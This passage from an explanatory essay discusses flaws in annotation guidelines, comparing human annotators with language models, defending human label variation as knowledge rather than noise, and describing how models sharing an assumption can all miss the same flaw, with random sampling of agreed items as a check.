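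No published study seems to have given annotators and models the same flawed guidelines and compared the flaws they reported. In the closest study, Hartmann asked 73 people and more than 40 versions of language models whether "they" in a comment was plural, generic or referred to one specific person. The best model was right 94.5% of the time, and only one person did better. A majority vote among the more qualified annotators was right 86.2% of the time.

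The instructions were inconsistent because they defined statements about "all X" as generic but listed "everyone" and "no one" as plural. The models tended to follow the list, but many people chose "generic", which counted as a mistake. Their comments led Hartmann to revise the categories. The flaw affected only three of the 174 comments. Hartmann also hadn't asked anyone to look for flaws, and a model told to criticise the instructions might have found the contradiction immediately.

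Researchers could compare annotators and models fairly by planting known flaws of all four kinds in a set of guidelines, as Manam and Quinn did with ambiguities, then paying annotators and prompting models to find them. People can probably judge the results reliably. For *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), reviewers checked whether research plans lacked details needed to carry them out. They agreed on whether a plan was ready in 92% of real cases (kappa 0.84).

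### Disagreement worth keeping

Most of these methods treat disagreement as a sign that something needs repair. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, rejects that assumption. It criticises statistical methods that treat annotators as "noisy sensors", faulty instruments measuring a single true value. Such methods can mistake cultural differences for random error.

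One study in their review compared how students and local people judged tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago. The local people marked more posts as aggressive, which the review attributes to a wish to protect their community. If a requester clarified the rules until everyone labelled like the students, agreement would rise, but the dataset would lose what the local people knew. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the two views can't both be right.

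Munir and colleagues also argue that the threat of rejection makes annotators hide their disagreement. A harsh pay scheme could therefore remove evidence of guideline flaws from the labels before anyone looks for it. They warn that people who check a model's answers tend to be swayed by them. The tutoring study's most successful method avoided this by hiding the models' labels from the experts.

The review shows that these problems recur across the research, but it doesn't measure how much disagreement comes from knowledge and how much from carelessness. Some projects also need a single answer, such as whether a pedestrian is in the road. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* suggests a compromise for researchers estimating a total. If 300 of 1,000 texts clearly fit a category and another 100 could reasonably go either way, they can report a share between 30% and 40% instead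 of forcing a decision on each text.

### Blind spots that people and models share

Comparing people with models can miss a flaw in the guidelines, since the two may agree only because they make the same assumption. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they may also learn what those people take for granted. For example, models trained mostly on American text might not flag the problem with giving every user a US suicide hotline number.

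There is mixed evidence on how similar models are. Peng and colleagues found that three leading models made largely different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16% on research reports and 21% on programming. But in a study by He and colleagues, models from the same company gave similar labels, and telling them to imitate particular experts made little difference. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a model made 50 judgements without using two of the five labels, while one human annotator used four and the other used all five. A second copy of that model would probably have agreed with it.

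If six models each miss a flaw 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, all six will miss it less than 0.1% of the time. But if they share an assumption that hides one flaw in ten, they will all miss at least 10% of flaws, however many similar models the requester adds.

A requester can guard against this by having someone check a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed. If 2% of those labels are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. The checker must be able to recognise the mistake, so someone who lives outside the United States should check the hotline answers.
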